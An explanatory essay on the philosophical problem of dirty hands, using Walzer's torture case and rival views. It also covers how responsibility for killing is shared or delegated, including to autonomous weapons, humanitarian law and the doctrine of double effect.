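# Dirty hands and whether responsibility for killing can be delegated

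## What are dirty hands, and what does it mean to be responsible for a killing?

In political philosophy, a person has dirty hands when they do what they ought to do, all things considered, and in doing it commit a real moral wrong. Most examples come from politics and war, where officials act on behalf of other people and can use violence. The phrase comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a communist leader, Hoederer, admits he has dirty hands up to the elbows and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Officials rarely do their own killing. They order it, approve it or send a weapon to do it, so a question about guilt soon becomes a question about who in a chain of people and machines is responsible for a death, and in what sense.

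### The leader and the hidden bombs

In *Political Action*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) imagines a politician who wins office during a long colonial war that he has always opposed and has pledged to end. He goes straight to the colonial capital to open talks with the rebels and finds the city in the middle of a terrorist campaign. His first decision is whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, the location of several bombs in apartment buildings around the city, set to go off within twenty-four hours. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, and said so often and angrily while campaigning, but he gives the order for the sake of the people in the buildings.

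Walzer adds in a note that the prisoner's own part in the bombing makes no difference, because even if he deserves punishment, he does not deserve torture. Nick and de Wijze (2023) write in *50 Years of Dirty Hands* that Walzer was thinking of the Algerian War of 1954 to 1962, and that he felt philosophers who either ruled out torture entirely or weighed its harms and benefits were making things too easy for themselves.

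The order is a case of dirty hands only if it was right and also wronged the prisoner. If the leader should have refused, he committed an ordinary wrong, perhaps with a sympathetic motive, and his hands are clean if the bombs made the torture permissible, however horrible the decision. Walzer holds that the leader is really guilty and does not merely feel guilty, a view many philosophers have found incoherent.

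People also call sewer cleaning dirty work and corrupt politicians dirty, but Christina Nick, a philosopher at Leeds, and de Wijze set both uses aside. Nick reserves the term "dirty hands" for conflicts that involve a serious violation or betrayal of a core moral value, so not every painful choice qualifies. Walzer's use of the term narrowed over time. His other example in 1973 was a candidate who buys a ward boss's support with school-building contracts, but his later writing confines dirty hands to cases where the survival of a whole community is threatened, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* recounts.

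*Do Dirty-Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations?* (Nick 2025) defines dirty hands more broadly, as any situation in which someone must choose between two incompatible moral demands and will violate something important either way. This includes dilemmas with no better option, such as a mother forced to pick which of her children will live. Walzer's case is narrower and in one way stranger, because there is a right choice and the leader makes it.

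The moral remainder is what a leader still owes or ought to feel after a justified act that wronged someone. Walzer mentions guilt, repentance and penance, and cites Robert Nozick's suggestion that a person who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. Nick thinks the literature has focused too much on the official's feelings and too little on the victims. Her example is the bombing of Claudy in Northern Ireland, where three car bombs killed nine people on 31 July 1972. In 2010 the Police Ombudsman concluded that a British minister, a cardinal and the chief constable had covered up the suspected involvement of a Catholic priest, who moved quietly to the Republic of Ireland. Arresting a priest in 1972 might well have made the violence worse.

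Nick assumes, without trying to prove it, that this was the officials' real motive. If it was, they had a strong reason for the cover-up, but they also denied justice to the bereaved. The government said in 2010 that it was profoundly sorry. It refused a further investigation. The families got compensation from the police and government only after a long legal fight, in a confidential settlement that admitted no liability. An apology and a payment are both ways of meeting a moral remainder, but Nick argues that the families are still looking for repair.

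### Five ways to be responsible for an air strike

Walzer's leader gives the order, but someone else carries it out on the prisoner, and Walzer discusses only the leader. Describing what each of them is responsible for requires several senses of "responsible". In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) take four senses from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (causal, role, legal and moral) and split moral responsibility into authorship of an act and deserving blame for it. A hypothetical air strike can show how the resulting five senses differ.

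An intelligence analyst reports that a farmhouse is an ammunition store. A commander approves an attack on it, and a pilot drops the bomb. In fact a family had moved in the day before, and four of them die.

*Causal responsibility* means being a cause of an outcome. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory: a cause is a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The analyst, the commander and the pilot all meet this test, but so do the clear weather and the mechanic who fuelled the aircraft, so we can conclude very little about blame from causation alone.

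*Responsibility for a task* comes with a role. The analyst's job was to find out who was in the house. Suppose a liaison officer also had the job of passing on reports about displaced families, and no report reached her. Her task bore directly on these deaths, and the family died even though she did it properly. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical systems, notes that responsibilities may be unassigned, duplicated or never communicated to the person who is supposed to have them. If nobody had the job of watching the farmhouse on the last day, that is a failure by whoever assigned the jobs.

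*Answerability* means being the person from whom others can properly demand reasons. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008), treats this as the basic kind of responsibility, which consists in being able to respond when asked why one did something. One can respond with a justification, which gives sufficient reasons for the act, or an excuse, which concedes that the act lacked such reasons but offers good reasons for the fear or confusion that produced it. A person who answers badly is still answerable. If an explosion throws the pilot against the release switch, however, he ordinarily has nothing to justify or excuse, because he did not act. The commander did act, so she is answerable even if her reasons were excellent. Answerability without blame is therefore an ordinary part of holding a command.

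The account a person owes for a killing also depends on who is asking for it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm caused by military teams of humans and machines, cites a declaration on responsible AI that treats responsibility as a relation between people. Our commander might owe one account to her superiors and a different one to the surviving relatives.

*Blameworthiness* usually requires that the person controlled the act and either knew what it would do or was at fault for not knowing. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of some duty or standard of care. If the analyst didn't know about the family because he skipped the last day's footage, he should have known. The pilot had full control of the bomb but, let us say, no way of checking the intelligence. He caused the deaths more directly than the analyst but seems much less to blame for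 them.

*Liability* is exposure to a consequence such as punishment, dismissal or an order to pay compensation. An employer can be liable without being to blame, as when a court makes it pay for an employee's negligence. People can also escape liability for acts they are to blame for. Walzer observes that most politicians with dirty hands go unpunished, largely because they acted in an official capacity.

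The leader in the torture case doesn't fit neatly under these headings. He is answerable and has a justification, yet on Walzer's account he has still committed a moral crime. The philosopher Neil Levy, whose view Nick discusses, replies that the leader has done something bad but isn't blameworthy for it, because he had no blameless option. Whether or not Levy is right, doing wrong is different from deserving blame, and an argument about killing can go wrong by inferring one from the other.

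### Handing over a killing

Delegation means giving another person or a machine a task together with some discretion over how, or whether, to carry it out. The commander delegates to the pilot if the pilot may break off the attack when he sees children in the yard. An ordinary bomb has no discretion, so nobody delegates to it. A machine that picks one building out of several has discretion in a minimal sense, although Porter and colleagues deny that this makes it a moral agent. They mark a machine's "decisions" with an asterisk to distinguish them from human ones, and they hold that machines can have tasks but not moral or legal duties.

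Three different claims about delegated killing are often made together. The first, the no-transfer claim, is that whoever delegates a killing keeps their own responsibility for it. Porter and colleagues come close to this claim when they argue that talk of transferring moral responsibility to an AI system can be dismissed as illegitimate, because such a system cannot bear any. But a machine's inability to bear responsibility does not prove that the human keeps it, since it might belong to nobody. Porter and colleagues mention the possibility that responsibility evaporates, but they do not accept it.

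A responsibility gap would be a harm for which someone ought to be responsible, but for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) traces the term to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias and distinguishes several gaps. There may be no human whom others can legitimately blame, no human who can explain why the decision came out as it did, or no human who was aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons would create a responsibility gap. Gaps can arise even without machines, and *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) points to work on group decisions in which no single member is responsible for the outcome. A gap in blame does not rule out liability, since a state could compensate bereaved families even if nobody deserved blame for the deaths.

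The human-decision claim is that a human must make the decision to kill, even if someone would be responsible for a machine's decision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one version, on which leaving such decisions to machines violates human dignity whatever the results. Not everyone who calls for human control believes this. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) notes that some people want control over the system so that they can assign responsibility, while others ask only to preserve human intent. A good test of whether someone holds the human-decision claim is whether they would still object to a machine making the decision once it was clear who would be responsible for the deaths.

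Accepting any one of these claims leaves the others open:

- Someone who accepts the no-transfer claim may think that a commander's responsibility covers every death her weapon causes, so that no gap arises, and may see nothing wrong in letting the weapon choose.
- Someone who believes in responsibility gaps may deny that delegators always keep their responsibility, and may also regard a gap as a price worth paying if fewer civilians die.
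- Someone who insists on a human decision may grant that a named officer would be fully responsible for every machine killing, or may think that responsibility can pass entirely from one human to another.

### Who selects the target and who releases the weapon

Much of the public argument is about "killer robots", a phrase that blurs important differences, such as who picks the target and who sets off the attack.

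| System | Who selects the target | Who releases the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted weapon | A person | A person, from a distance |
| Decision-support system | Software proposes or ranks targets; a person chooses | A person orders the attack |
| Autonomous weapon | The machine, after a person activates it | The machine |

A remotely piloted drone hardly changes the farmhouse strike. The pilot sits in another country, but the same people make the same choices. With a decision-support system, software puts the farmhouse on a list and the commander approves it. With an autonomous weapon, the commander launches an aircraft with an area to search and a description of what ammunition stores look like, and the aircraft finds the farmhouse and bombs it. She may not know which building it will hit, or when, as Anews stressed in its November 2026 coverage of diplomatic talks on these weapons.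 This uncertainty bears directly on the knowledge condition for blame. It can arise without artificial intelligence, which some autonomous weapons don't use.

Autonomy from human control is a matter of degree, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Military writers often describe a human as *in the loop* if the weapon does nothing without her, *on the loop* if she can intervene while it acts, and otherwise *out of the loop*. *Warfare* (2026) classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area as autonomous, because once it is running it selects and engages targets by itself. The gun counts as autonomous even though a commander can switch it off, which might place her on the loop. *Warfare* also classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as autonomous, because a human's ability to monitor and react is so much weaker than the machine's. Those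 two systems mainly shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, so they are weak precedents for machines that select people.

### The rules on conduct in war

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, applies to all of these systems. Three of its rules matter most here.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. An ammunition store is a lawful target, but a family home ordinarily is not. The attackers who struck the farmhouse mistook a home for an ammunition store, which is different from deliberately bombing a family.

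*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. It does not compare the number of dead on each side. If the farmhouse really were an ammunition store and the family lived next door, the strike might still be lawful even if the commander expected all four of them to die, provided the store was important enough. The law thus permits some killings of civilians that the attacker foresees, which leaves open whether a lawful strike can wrong the people it kills. The law does not permit any torture, so Walzer's leader breaks the law as well as his own principles.

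*Precaution* requires taking feasible steps to spare civilians. The commander should verify the target, consider a smaller bomb or a different time, warn people where circumstances allow, and call off the attack if the store turns out to be a home. Skipping the footage in the original example was a failure of precaution, even though nobody meant to harm a civilian.

Autonomous weapons make all three harder to apply. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned, Anews reported, that compliance is a challenge because the effects of such weapons are difficult to predict and limit. *Warfare* describes a continuing dispute over whether machines can judge context well enough, or ever will. If they cannot, a commander must weigh military advantage against civilian lives before launching one, for buildings she has not seen.

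## Can the right act leave the person who does it guilty?

Walzer's argument about dirty hands also began with the rules of war. In the winter of 1971–72, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* ran three articles on those rules, and Walzer thought the three writers' real disagreement was over whether a person can face a choice in which both options are wrong. Thomas Nagel, in "War and Massacre", feared that this happens whenever someone must either break an important moral principle or let a disaster happen. R.B. Brandt thought it impossible, because careful calculation would always show that one option was right or that it did not matter which the person took. R.M. Hare explained how someone might wrongly believe he faced such a choice. The simple principles that people learn as children can clash with the conclusions of more critical thinking, which Hare held should settle the matter.

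In *Torture and the Problem of Dirty Hands*, Meisels (2007) describes Nagel's dilemma as a conflict between two kinds of principle. Under the principle of utility, we should produce as much good and as little evil as possible, while absolutist principles limit what we may do to people whatever the consequences. Nagel thinks that both belong to ordinary moral thought and that no common measure can rank them. One of his examples is torturing someone to prevent a disaster, where he regards both torturing and refusing as wrong.

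Walzer accepts that the conflict is real, but unlike Nagel he says what the leader should do. If the leader refuses to have the prisoner tortured, he lets people die and may fail in the duties of an office that makes him responsible for outcomes. So he should give the order, which makes him guilty of a moral crime. For Walzer, the only evidence that such a man is both good and fit for politics is his willingness to acknowledge his guilt, and perhaps to do penance for it.

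### Utilitarian accounts of moral rules

A utilitarian will say that if the torture produced the best outcome, the leader is not guilty of anything. Whether that is right depends partly on what moral rules are, and Walzer replies to three utilitarian accounts of them.

On the simplest account, there are no rules, and the leader should choose by considering his alternatives, what he knows and what is likely to follow. He may make a terrible mistake, but if he calculates carefully and in good faith he cannot commit a crime. Someone brought up to decide everything this way would have no inhibition against torture to overcome. Walzer thinks it improbable that anyone's moral life is like this. People share rules with others, are constrained by them and have to explain themselves when they break them. This leader had also repeatedly denounced torture to the people who elected him.

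A more plausible utilitarian view accepts moral rules, but only as summaries of earlier calculations. On this view, "never torture" means that torture has nearly always done more harm than good. The rule saves time in ordinary cases and is a warning to think hard in unusual ones. A leader who thinks hard and still finds that torture is best does no wrong by breaking the rule, and he might even be proud that he acted where others would only have worried. Walzer replies that people do not treat moral rules this way. They rarely feel proud of breaking them, and when they defend themselves they offer excuses as well as justifications.

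Walzer relies on the philosopher J.L. Austin's distinction between an excuse, which typically admits fault, and a justification, which typically denies it. Hamlet offers both in one line when he tells his mother that he must be cruel only to be kind. With "I must be cruel" he admits the cruelty and pleads that he has no choice, and with "to be kind" he claims that good will come of it. He does not claim that the good makes him any less cruel, and Walzer thinks the leader is in the same position.

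On Hare's utilitarian account, guilt can be useful even when the act was right. Most people calculate badly, so it is better on the whole if they value the rules more highly than a perfect calculator would, and feel guilty when they break them. A leader who dreads this guilt will order torture only when disaster is close and almost certain. Walzer objects that a leader who accepted this explanation would tend to stop feeling guilty, since he would know that he had done nothing wrong. The guilt is therefore useful mainly in people who reject the utilitarian explanation. Guilt is also painful, so the utilitarian ends up in favour of making a leader suffer when he has done nothing wrong.

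In a note, Walzer considers another view, which he finds in Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that guilt depends on the outcome. The leader who authorized the torture is guilty if the prisoner says nothing and the bombs go off, but can give up his guilt if the police find them in time. Walzer accepts that the leader will be relieved if they do, but sees no reason why a good man who knew the torture was wrong should then think himself justified, especially since luck and many other causes will have contributed to the good outcome.

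These replies are good evidence of how people think, but weaker evidence that they are right. Walzer concedes that moral rules perhaps *ought* to be guidelines and claims only that in fact they are not. Hare could accept everything Walzer says about excuses and guilt and attribute it to upbringing.

Meisels thinks Walzer gives utilitarians too little credit. She argues that a rule-utilitarian, who judges acts by the rules that do most good when people generally follow them, can have dirty hands too. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher C.A.J. Coady grants that such a theorist could keep a ban on torture even when ordinary calculations favor breaking it, and give it up only in a dire emergency. But in that emergency, the theory makes the torture simply right, with nothing wrong about it. Coady's view seems stronger, because a rule-utilitarian who thinks the ban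 still applies in the emergency should tell the leader to obey it.

### The charge of contradiction

Walzer's critics also have a shorter objection, which is that he contradicts himself. Let *a* be the act of ordering the torture, and let O(*a*) mean that the leader ought to do it. The argument needs four claims:

1. The leader ought to order the torture: O(*a*).
2. Ordering the torture is wrong.
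3. If an act is wrong, one ought not to do it. So if *a* is wrong, O(not-*a*).
4. If one ought to do an act, it is not also true that one ought not to do it: O(*a*) implies not-O(not-*a*).

Since the order is wrong, O(not-*a*). Since the leader ought to give it, not-O(not-*a*). Both cannot be true.

The principle that O(*a*) implies not-O(not-*a*) is standard in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, and there is a good argument for it. If the leader ought to give the order and also ought not to give it, then presumably he ought to do both. He can't do both, and it is odd to say that someone ought to do what he cannot.

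Coady points out that believers in dirty hands think the whole act, in its context, is wrong, and that it is still right to do it. This is a stronger claim than saying the act is right by one standard and wrong by another, which is no more contradictory than calling a remark legal but rude. Walzer often says that a dirty-handed act is right "in utilitarian terms", which might seem to make only the weaker claim, but he later called his position "provocative and paradoxical".

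The philosopher Michael Stocker accepts both of Walzer's claims but denies that "wrong" implies "ought not to do it". He argues that some moral judgements guide action, while others evaluate an act without implying that anyone should avoid it. When the leader is deciding, the harm to the prisoner counts as a reason against the order, but the lives in the apartment buildings outweigh it. The harm counts again in the judgement of what he did, where nothing cancels it. Stocker calls this double-counting. He also gives weight to "impossible oughts", requirements that the agent cannot meet. A natural example is a duty to save everyone in the buildings without torturing anybody. If W(*a*) is the judgement that the act was wrong, then O(*a*) and W(*a*) can both be true, because W(*a*) does not imply O(not-*a*).

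The contradiction is gone, but calling an act wrong no longer implies that one shouldn't do it, which raises the question of what it does add. If it adds only that something bad happened, a utilitarian can agree. Stocker must also give up the principle that "ought" implies "can", at least for some oughts. And he thinks that double-counting occurs throughout moral life, so it cannot by itself explain why torture dirties a leader's hands and a broken lunch date doesn't.

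A defender of Stocker could answer that "wrong" adds a fact about the prisoner. The leader has wronged *him*, and he may resent it and demand an apology however many people the order saved. This seems to me the most promising way to give the word content. It changes the claim slightly, from "the act is wrong" to "the act wrongs someone", and a critic may still doubt that wronging someone makes the leader guilty.

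Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, similarly argues that reasons do not disappear when other reasons defeat them, so an act can be justified and still be bad. His main example is punishment. A judge who is right to send someone to prison still makes that person suffer, and the suffering is still bad.

### The rival answers and the torture case

Philosophers who reject Stocker's distinction have to give up another claim. Kai Nielsen, for instance, denies that the order is wrong. The main positions differ as follows.

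| Position | Should the leader order the torture? | Does he do wrong if he orders it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lesser evil (Nielsen) | Yes | No, though he will feel guilty |
| Absolutism | No | Yes, like anyone else who orders torture |
| Necessity overrides morality | Yes, for reasons outside morality | Yes, morally |
| Unresolved conflict (Nagel) | Morality gives no answer | Yes, and also if he refuses |
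| Guidance and evaluation separated (Stocker) | Yes | Yes |

**The lesser evil.** Nielsen calls the idea of dirty hands a conceptual confusion. On his view, a leader facing two evils should choose the lesser, and he acts rightly in doing so. He will feel guilty, but that doesn't make him guilty. One needn't be a utilitarian to agree. W.D. Ross held that duties such as keeping promises and not harming people are *prima facie*, meaning that each binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Coady observes that on Ross's view, a person who conscientiously weighs the duties and acts on the result has done no wrong.

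This gives the leader clear guidance and makes sense of his distress, but it deals less well with the prisoner. Nielsen could say that the state owes him medical care and money, since people can owe compensation without having done wrong. A fire brigade, for example, might owe a shopkeeper for soaking his stock while saving the house next door. But a torture victim seems to have a different kind of complaint from the shopkeeper's, and an official would not answer it by telling him that the order was entirely right. Howard Curzer, whose view Meisels discusses, attributes the remaining dirt to character, because a good person has a settled disposition never to torture and so feels ashamed of giving the order even when duty requires it. That may be true of the leader, but it doesn't explain the prisoner's complaint.

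An absolutist about torture thinks the leader should refuse to authorize it. The obvious objection is that refusing sacrifices the people in the apartment buildings, and Walzer has accused absolutists of refusing to think about what it means for the heavens to fall.

Coady thinks absolutists can say more in their defence than this suggests. They usually make only a few prohibitions absolute and care about consequences everywhere else. Their opponents have absolutes too, such as the utilitarian's rule always to bring about the best outcome. And our conviction that torture is always wrong may well be firmer than any we have about maximising happiness. Jeremy Waldron, quoted by Meisels, adds that most people will draw a line somewhere. Someone willing to torture a terrorist may still refuse to torture the terrorist's relatives, even if that were the only way to make him talk.

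The case may also mislead, because the prisoner only "probably" knows where the bombs are, and readers can easily assume without noticing that torture will make him tell the truth in time. Henry Shue once allowed that torture might be permissible in an extreme case of this sort, but he later dismissed such cases as "dreamland" and opposed torture in practice without exception. These doubts are a good reason not to base any policy on the story, but they don't settle what we should think of the leader if the facts really were as Walzer describes them.

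Philosophers disagree about whether the leader's hands are clean if he refuses to torture and the bombs go off. When Walzer returned to his argument in *Dirty Hands Revisited* (2023), he held that a politician who refuses to torture keeps his hands clean but fails in his responsibility to protect people. Nick disagrees because, on her definition, the leader violates something important whether or not he refuses, so he cannot stay clean once he faces the choice. De Wijze, in *Torture and Liberalism*, also thinks that whoever makes such a decision ends up with dirty hands either way. Walzer's view is harsher on the leader, because the only option that would dirty his hands is the one he ought to take.

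**Necessity from outside.** On one reading, Machiavelli places the conflict between morality and something else, such as reasons of state. Coady explains this reading by distinguishing the claim that morality is *comprehensive*, meaning that it bears on every decision, from the claim that it is *dominant*, meaning that it overrides all other reasons wherever it applies. A believer in necessity accepts that morality condemns the torture but denies that morality is dominant. On this view, the leader morally ought to refuse but ought, all things considered, to give the order. These claims don't contradict each other because "ought" has a different sense in each. Political realists such as E.H. Carr go further and deny that ethical standards apply to relations between states at all, which leaves little reason for remorse.

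The view is consistent, but it describes the torture case badly. The leader wants to stop people from dying in explosions, which is clearly a moral reason. It makes more sense to treat necessity as a force outside morality when the reason is one's own survival, and even then one may doubt that it should override morality. Coady cites the diary of Hanna Levy-Haas, a survivor of the Belsen concentration camp. A fellow Marxist in the camp, a professor, argued to her that the need to survive had superseded morality. She understood the argument but rejected it because it required her to betray her principles to save her own life.

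If the prisoner's claim and the lives in the buildings are both moral considerations, the conflict must be within morality. Walzer later described it as a conflict between rights, which normally prevail, and a "utilitarianism of extremity" that overrides them in rare emergencies. Another version appeals to the leader's role. He took on the job of protecting people, so perhaps he must do things that a private person may not.

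Coady finds the appeal to roles odd. A role carries moral duties only if general morality supports it, so a Mafia hit man has no moral duty to murder informers. In an emergency, general morality usually overrides the duties of a role, as when a doctor breaks a patient's confidence to save a life. The leader's role would instead have to override one of the deepest prohibitions of general morality.

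A more basic difficulty is explaining why the claim of the people in the buildings takes priority over the prisoner's. If their claim is weightier on some common scale, the account begins to look like Ross's view, and the leader seems to have done no wrong. If there is no common scale, it is hard to see how their claim could take priority. This priority also separates dirty hands from what Coady considers a true moral dilemma, in which morality counts equally against both options and the agent is unjustified whichever he takes. In a case of dirty hands, one option is necessary. By this test Walzer's leader is not in Nagel's dilemma, although Walzer began his article with it.

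Walzer's best defence is probably to combine a ranking of the claims, which tells the leader what to do, with Stocker's separate judgement of the act. The combination is consistent, but its truth depends on whether the prisoner's complaint still stands after the claims are ranked, and logic alone can't decide that.

**Excuse without justification.** Meisels avoids the conflict differently, by holding that nothing justifies torture but that an official who resorts to it in a catastrophe might have an excuse. In criminal law, necessity is usually a justification, because the defendant chose the lesser evil and so did nothing wrong, while duress is usually an excuse, because the act was still wrong. Meisels thinks duress is the closer analogy for an official who has hours to prevent a massacre.

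Coady considers this an unlikely reading of the dirty hands tradition, and one that makes the tradition much less interesting. It also fits Walzer's leader poorly. He gives the order because he has considered the matter and decided that he must, not because he is swept along by fear, and he would presumably give it again.

### What the leader owes afterwards

If the leader is guilty, he presumably has to do something about it. Walzer compares three traditions' views on what the leader must do, using Machiavelli, Max Weber and Albert Camus to represent them.

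Machiavelli taught that a man who founds or reforms a republic must do terrible things, as Romulus did when he murdered his brother. Walzer rejects the common reading that Machiavelli thought good results justify cruelty, because Machiavelli claimed to teach rulers "how not to be good", and a ruler whose cruelty was justified would not need that lesson. A ruler who succeeds gets power and glory, while one who does bad things badly gets nothing, however good his intentions. Machiavelli doesn't say what either of them should think of himself. If Walzer's leader followed Machiavelli, he would find the bombs and enjoy the praise, with no further mention of the prisoner.

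Weber's politician is a tragic hero. He takes up violence knowing what it is, gives up his soul to do good and suffers for it ever after. Walzer wants politicians to have a similar inner life, but he distrusts a penalty that the guilty man sets for himself, because nobody else can tell how much the man suffers or whether he is a hypocrite. Walzer thinks the suffering sometimes needs public expression, to confirm that the act was wrong, and that it also needs a limit, because it is dangerous to live under rulers who believe they have lost their souls.

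Later writers have tried to specify what the leader should feel. Regret seems too weak, since a bystander could feel it. Remorse seems to imply that he had no justification. De Wijze proposes "tragic remorse", which combines remorse for the violation with a recognition that other people's evil forced the choice on him. De Wijze thinks it should also move the leader to explain himself to the people affected and repair what he can. That answers part of Walzer's complaint about Weber, though the leader still decides how much repair is enough.

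Walzer prefers the view in Camus's play *The Just Assassins*. Its heroes are Russian terrorists who kill, accept that they are criminals and are ready to die for it. They go to the scaffold happy because their execution completes the act and ends their guilt. Walzer finds this extreme but takes from it the sensible doctrine that someone who commits a definite crime should suffer a definite penalty, after which his hands are as clean as human hands can be. A milder Christian example comes from Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, who suggested that soldiers who had killed in war might abstain from communion for three years.

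Walzer compares a political leader who has dirty hands with someone who practises civil disobedience. The state punishes the person who breaks its law for moral reasons, but no authority except a priest in the confessional can penalise a leader who breaks a moral rule for reasons of state. Walzer says that if there were an authority to punish leaders, dirty hands would be no problem, because we would honour the leader for the good he did and punish him for the bad.

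Walzer also has a practical reason for wanting a penalty. Politicians commit crimes that they only *think* they ought to commit. The leader may be wrong about what the prisoner knows or whether there was another way to find the bombs. Walzer doesn't want politicians to override moral rules too quickly or too often, and a leader who expects to be penalized for the order has more reason to check.

### Objections to punishing him

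Neil Levy, who denies that the leader is blameworthy, thinks that punishing him would be immoral and counterproductive. Meisels notes that the public may want its officials to break the ban on torture in an emergency, since the public is in danger. She argued in 2008 that it is wrong to punish someone for doing what we wanted him to do.

Levy's argument depends on the leader having no blameless option, and Walzer's 2023 answer casts some doubt on this. If the leader could have kept his hands clean by refusing, he had at least one way to avoid the crime. Levy can reply that the leader would have deserved blame for the deaths instead. I find that reply fairly strong, because it would be strange to say both that he ought to give the order and that he could have escaped all blame by refusing.

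Walzer might add that the leader chose to enter politics, knowing what politicians sometimes have to do. Zaibert doubts that this sets politicians apart, citing Adam Czerniaków and Chaim Rumkowski, whom the Nazis put in charge of the Jewish populations of the Warsaw and Łódź ghettos. When the Nazis ordered Czerniaków to help deport children, he killed himself. Rumkowski cooperated with deportations in the belief that he could save more people that way, and historians have judged him everything from a collaborator to a hero. Neither man chose his position the way a candidate for office does. If Rumkowski's hands were dirty, it was not because he chose the job, and it is doubtful that such a choice could determine whether someone deserves punishment.

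In *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'*, De Wijze (2013) agrees with Walzer that punishment is necessary but concedes that the standard justifications for it don't fit. Deterrence would discourage later leaders from doing what they ought to do. Retribution requires that the leader deserve to suffer, which is the point in dispute. A punishment meant to communicate condemnation would condemn him for an order that the people punishing him think he was right to give.

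Walzer ended his article with a further difficulty. If the leader did the right thing, the people who punish him get their own hands dirty and must find some way to bear a penalty themselves. Coady points out that each penalty would then require another for the people who imposed it, without end. The regress would stop if the leader accepted a penalty voluntarily, for example by resigning or by pleading guilty in court. But then he is once again setting his own penalty, unless the court sets it.

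Meisels proposes keeping the legal ban on torture absolute and letting judges excuse an official afterwards in a catastrophic case. She draws on Meir Dan-Cohen's distinction between *conduct rules*, which tell people how to behave, and *decision rules*, which tell judges what to do with those who have misbehaved. Ideally, the security services would hear only the conduct rule, "never torture", and would not know that an excuse existed. In practice, officials have lawyers and will learn of it. The proposal still has an advantage over outright justification, because an official would have to go before a court, explain what he did to the prisoner and risk conviction. He would therefore be answerable even if the judges excused him.

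Coady thinks that a leader who pleads necessity should also try to change the circumstances that left him no better choice, so that nobody faces the same choice again. Neither guilt nor punishment changes those circumstances, which usually result from other people's decisions and sometimes from his own earlier ones. Coady suggests that politicians who inherit an unjust war might remove belligerent officials and rethink the colonial policies and alliances that fed the fighting. Walzer's leader had already promised to end the colonial war. If he saves the people in the buildings and then lets the peace talks lapse, there will be more bombs and more prisoners, and it will be much harder to believe that he had no choice.

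## Which killings in war dirty the hands?

St Augustine held that someone who kills in a just war with a just intention does nothing wrong. Walzer describes Augustine's melancholy soldier, who knows that his war is just and that killing is still terrible. The soldier grieves, as a good man would, but he has nothing to confess. Basil went a little further, suggesting that soldiers stay away from communion for three years. Walzer reads him as treating killing as a kind of impurity, close to guilt but not the same.

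A soldier has dirty hands only if he was right to kill and also wronged the person he killed, assuming that a right act can also be a wrong. Grief over the death is not enough. Whether he wronged the person depends on who that person was and how the death came about.

### Enemy soldiers

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer defends the ordinary view that soldiers may kill each other. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, finds three principles in the book. Two match the legal rules of distinction and proportionality. The third is that combatants who follow these rules fight permissibly, whatever their side is fighting for. On this view, a British and a German infantryman who shot at each other in 1940 did not wrong each other, although Germany was the aggressor.

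The philosopher Jeff McMahan leads a revisionist school that rejects this equality. He calls a person morally "liable" to be killed if that person has lost the right not to be killed, typically by being responsible for an unjust threat. If a guard draws a gun on an armed bank robber, the robber can't shoot him and plead self-defence, because the guard is entitled to threaten him. McMahan thinks the same of soldiers who defend their country against aggression. They have done nothing to lose their right to life, so an invader who kills one of them wrongs him, even if the invader follows every rule of war.

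A killing by an invader would usually be an ordinary wrong, perhaps with an excuse, because the invader should not have been fighting. There may be exceptions. Coady's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses Victor Tadros's argument that one may join a war one knows to be unjust to make one's own side fight with more restraint. Someone who did this might kill defenders for a good reason and still wrong them. Coady doubts that one person could restrain an army enough to make up for the killings he would have to commit or condone. He is more sympathetic to a conscript who limits the harm around him and looks for a chance to desert.

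McMahan's view may also imply that some defenders dirty their hands. If soldiers lose their right to life by being responsible for an unjust threat, a deceived teenage conscript in the invading army may have lost very little of that right. The defender who shoots him might be justified only because the alternative was worse, and in that case he may owe more than grief.

### Civilians who die as a side effect

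The usual way of defending attacks that kill civilians is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed. It permits an act that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

1. The act is permissible in itself, such as an attack on a lawful target.
2. The agent intends only the good effect.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the agent brings about the good one.
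4. The good effect is important enough to outweigh the bad one.

A pilot who bombs an ammunition store may foresee that the blast will kill a man next door. His plan would work just as well if the man were away that night. A pilot who bombs the man's house to frighten the garrison into surrender needs him to be at home. The third condition rules out the second attack, even if each attack would kill one man and save the same number of people.

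Critics often complain that the doctrine is too easy to satisfy, since an attacker can nearly always say that he was aiming at something else. Walzer therefore argues that soldiers must not only lack the intention to kill civilians but also intend *not* to kill them, which they show by taking care and accepting some risk. His example is General Omar Bradley's use of heavy bombers near Saint-Lô in July 1944 to break through the German lines. Some bombs missed the target area and killed or wounded several hundred American soldiers. Bradley's account does not mention how many French civilians were hurt. Walzer accepts that Bradley did not intend to kill civilians, but argues that nobody can say he intended not to kill them unless he had thought through other ways of making the attack. Walzer admits that he cannot say exactly how much care is enough, but he thinks most campaigns fall well short.

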